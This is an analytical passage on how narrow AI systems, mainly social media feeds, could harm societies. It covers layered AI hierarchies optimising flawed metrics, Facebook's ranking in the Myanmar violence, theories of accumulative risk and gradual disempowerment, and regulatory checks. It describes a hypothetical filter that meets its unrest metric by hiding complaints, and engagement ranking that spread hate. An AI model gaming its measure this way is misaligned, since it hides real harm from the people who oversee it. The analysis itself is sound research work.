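1. Firms and governments merge their data systems because it makes them more efficient.
2. They use one AI system to optimise what another one measures. For example, software might adjust an employee's work according to a second system's assessment of their mental and physical health.
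3. Higher systems begin to set the objectives and choose the training data of lower ones, which human designers mostly do now. One might adjust the rules of a social media filter to minimise the risk of unrest, as estimated by yet another system.
4. The higher systems are hard to train. Their decisions have consequences only through the systems below them, so it takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right.
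5. Developers cut the training short, and serious errors at the top become more likely.

In the unrest example, such an error could arise if the system that estimates unrest relies on public posts. The filter could then lower the estimate by hiding complaints, even if people were as angry as before. The system at the top would record a success, and the government would discover the error only when a crowd gathered.

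Errors also build up from level to level. Suppose each level's measure of success has a correlation of 0.9 with the aim of the level above. If the errors are independent, the correlation with the top level's aim falls to 0.9³, or about 0.73, after three steps and to about 0.59 after five. Optimisation would probably make this worse, because a system trained hard on a flawed measure tends to exploit the flaws.

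Parts of this already exist in commercial feeds. Kuaishou's reinforcement-learning system partly determines what other networks' predictions are used for. Spotify's 60-day goal for podcasts involves the delay in Tennenbaum's fourth step, but the company estimates the result from early listening instead of waiting the full 60 days. Pinterest's penalty for quickly abandoned posts looked successful until longer measurement revealed the harm.

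Chatbots are a closer example of AI systems judging one another. Developers commonly train one model to score another's replies, as with the reward model in the persuasion experiments. But these models are general, so they provide little evidence about narrow systems.

Each of these examples has only two or three levels and sits inside a single company. People chose the top-level objective, and at Pinterest they noticed the error and fixed it. Spotify's shortcut is also fairly safe because the real result is known after two months and can be used to correct the estimate. Tennenbaum's supersystem would span employers, clinics, schools and media, and no person would choose most of its objectives. The examples are not small versions of that supersystem, but they do make the problem of late feedback credible.

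Tennenbaum admits that human hierarchies have the same difficulties, and thinks that attempts to run a whole society by strict criteria have generally ended in disaster. The societies that last leave people room to decide for themselves. This is a good argument against building a supersystem, but it is also a reason to expect that one would work badly and so may not keep control of a population for long.

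### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The gravest harm anyone has blamed on a feed took place in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's security forces began a campaign against Rohingya Muslims in Rakhine State, killing and raping civilians and burning hundreds of villages. Marzuki Darusman, the chair of a UN inquiry, told the Human Rights Council that three-quarters of a million people had fled to Bangladesh and at least 10,000 had died (UN Geneva, 2018).

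That inquiry, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, named the army as the main perpetrator and called for senior officers to be investigated for genocide. It described how the Rohingya had been gradually excluded from the nation since the 1960s and stigmatised by the state for decades. Extremist Buddhist groups had spread dehumanising language for years, and the authorities had condoned and repeated their claims.

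The mission was more cautious about Facebook. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. It also found Facebook's response slow and ineffective. But it said the extent to which posts had led to real violence still needed to be examined. Darusman had gone further in earlier remarks reported by Time, saying that social media had played a "determining role".

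Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) blamed the ranking much more. It concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its algorithms promoted whatever kept people engaged, including incitement. Amnesty relied partly on internal documents leaked by the whistle-blower Frances Haugen in 2021. In one, from 2016, Meta's researchers wrote that the company's recommendation systems made the problem of extremism grow.

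In 2020, three years after the atrocities against the Rohingya, Meta found that its own automatic recommendations accounted for over 70 per cent of the views of a video by an anti-Rohingya preacher. The finding shows what the software could do in Myanmar, but it is only indirect evidence about what happened in 2017.

After a false rape accusation on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay in 2014, activists and Facebook released stickers with a message of peace for users to post under hateful content. According to one of the activists, the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement, without distinguishing objection from approval, and showed the hateful posts to more people.

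Facebook also paid publishers in Myanmar according to the clicks and views their articles received. Amnesty International cites research by Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, on the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there. Six were legitimate news media in 2015, before the payments began, but only two were by 2017 and none by 2018. Rio told Amnesty that some of the people behind the new sites had no political motive and simply published what paid. The way publishers learned from these rewards looks more like conditioning than any other part of the story.

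Meta commissioned and paid for a review by BSR (2018), a non-profit consultancy that kept editorial control and interviewed 60 people in Myanmar. Writing for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) summarised the review as concluding that, before 2018, Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence. BSR itself emphasised deep-rooted discrimination and a minority of users who exploited the platform. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that the review was less of an admission than the news coverage suggested.

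Neither the UN mission nor BSR examined the ranking algorithms, according to Amnesty, so their caution isn't evidence that the algorithms played no part. Amnesty did examine them, but five years later and largely through documents about Facebook in general. Nobody has measured how much the ranking added to the violence, so one can only ask what would probably have happened without each cause.

A campaign of this kind would not have happened without Myanmar's army. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) lists deadly clashes between Buddhists and Muslims in 2013 and 2014, which fits the UN mission's account of a long-growing conflict. The soldiers also acted under a single command and did not need social media to identify their targets.

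Better moderation might have greatly changed what people saw. In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar, and activists warned the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017. By November 2018 it had 99 new reviewers. Warofka reports that Facebook's own systems had found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar that summer, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. These percentages exclude hate speech that Facebook did not act on. According to an internal document from 2019, the company acted on about 2 per cent of all hate speech on the platform.

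With a chronological feed, people would still have seen hateful posts from pages they followed and friends who shared them. Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the army, posted on his own page that the country had no Rohingya race. Ranking probably spread such posts further and rewarded the people who wrote them. Ranking seems to have been an aggravating cause, less important than the army's decisions and decades of persecution, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the lack of moderation.

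Myanmar therefore supports a limited version of the claim about narrow systems. Software that only maximised engagement may have helped make mass violence more likely where powerful people already wanted it. Deep learning may not have mattered much, since the stickers would have backfired even if the software had only counted reactions. The army, not the software, was in control throughout, and in 2021 it seized the rest of the government.

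The risk remains. Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and found 612 posts with hate speech serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. It warns that weaker moderation could bring back the earlier climate of hate.

### Theories of slow harm

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways AI could damage a society without a sudden disaster. The most modest proposal, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), is that AI could be a risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example of a risk factor is war between great powers, because it could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

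Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think existing AI may be a risk factor even without general intelligence. Recommender systems might increase polarization and spread false information. Politicians would then find it harder to compromise on climate laws, and fewer people would accept vaccines in a pandemic. As a result, more people would die from warming and from the virus, even though the AI system caused neither.

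Small effects could matter a great deal through this pathway, because a slight weakening of a society's response applies to every danger it faces. If polarization raised the risk of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, no experiment could detect the change, but it would matter enormously if the catastrophe could kill billions. The first step of the argument is the weakest, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen largely take it as given that feeds cause extreme polarization, while the later field experiments found small effects or none. They also leave out most of AI's benefits, so they don't try to show that the overall risk has gone up.

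Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also worked on the simulated political feed that learned to polarize its users, contrasts two kinds of catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In a "decisive" one, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse.

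Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation and fake media have destroyed trust, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash. People can't cooperate to restore order because they believe nothing they are told, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

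Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest on how harms interact. A blackout is worse in a country where people don't trust the government, so adding up separate estimates of each harm would understate the total. But the scenario depends on AI agents, AI-designed pathogens and mass unemployment, which go far beyond systems that rank social media feeds. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Without some estimate of it, it is hard to tell a society that is close to collapse from one that is coping.

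Gradual disempowerment is the most ambitious of these theories and the least dependent on manipulation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, that reason would disappear. People could still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on the state by striking, refusing to serve or taking their money elsewhere.

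Each loss of human influence would make the next more likely. For example, companies could spend the profits from replacing workers on changing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently leave people unable to influence what happens to them.

Narrow systems can't cause the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their theory assumes machines that outcompete people in almost every role. They contrast such machines with earlier, narrower automation, which left people other work to move into. Their discussion of culture is more relevant to narrow systems. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Feeds have already weakened people's control over which ideas spread, and creators now make what the feeds rank highly.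 But the writers and readers are still human, and a feed that everyone abandoned would have no influence.

### Checks that could stop the accumulation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. A society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition would be very unusual.

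It is fair to object to the scenarios that people would notice and coordinate, but the papers do address this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state would undermine resistance in each of them. Jedlička expects resistance itself to bring major social conflict, which could do more damage than the technology that provoked it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a broader reason for calm. It compares AI to electricity, which was transformative but took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Institutions adapt while a technology spreads. For instance, after automated trading contributed to the flash crash of 2010, regulators introduced new automatic pauses in trading. The essay also describes a survey of about 50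 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Companies are slow to adopt AI where mistakes are costly and visible. This is a good answer to forecasts in which AI suddenly runs hospitals, courts and welfare offices, and it makes Tennenbaum's supersystem seem distant. It is a weaker answer for feeds, because their mistakes cost the company little and are hard to see. Ranking systems also already reach billions of people, so slow adoption can no longer protect anyone from them. The flash crash is a misleading precedent for feeds, since everyone could see prices collapse within minutes, while a drift of 0.03 SD in public opinion would go unnoticed.

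Competition is a more specific check with the same mixed record. It lets users switch to another service and makes different feeds more likely to push people in different directions. But companies that compete for the same attention have reason to copy whatever holds it best, so their products may push people the same way. Facebook also had almost no rival in Myanmar, where competition was most needed.

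People also learn to resist influence. Walking prompts lost most of their effect within about ten days, and societies have gradually become warier of spam and online propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues compare this wariness to antibodies, and worry that AI will produce new methods of influence faster than people can get used to them. A ranking system that keeps learning could also exploit that resistance, as the peace stickers did.

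Audits could detect harms that users don't notice. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to data. An outside auditor can check whether a company assessed its risks properly, but establishing what a feed did to its users is much harder, because that usually takes an experiment and the company controls the feed. In 2018 Facebook couldn't even give the UN mission figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

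The law that comes closest to Tennenbaum's fear is the ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover since August of that year. The ban covers an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
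- it aims to distort people's behaviour, or in fact does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

The ban applies to narrow systems as well as general ones, so it is wider than the Act's rules on systemic risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes those rules as covering only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".

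A gambling app that learned to target people in debt would be an obvious candidate for the ban. An ordinary feed is much less likely to fall under it. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, but it is less clear whether a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative if a network learned it and nobody noticed. The preamble also exempts common and legitimate advertising practices.

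The bigger obstacle is that the effect on each person is small. A feed that moved ten million people by 0.03 standard deviations could change the result of an election without appreciably impairing anyone's ability to decide. The Digital Services Act suits this case better, because the duty that TikTok breached, according to the European Commission's preliminary findings, also covers risks to elections and public debate.
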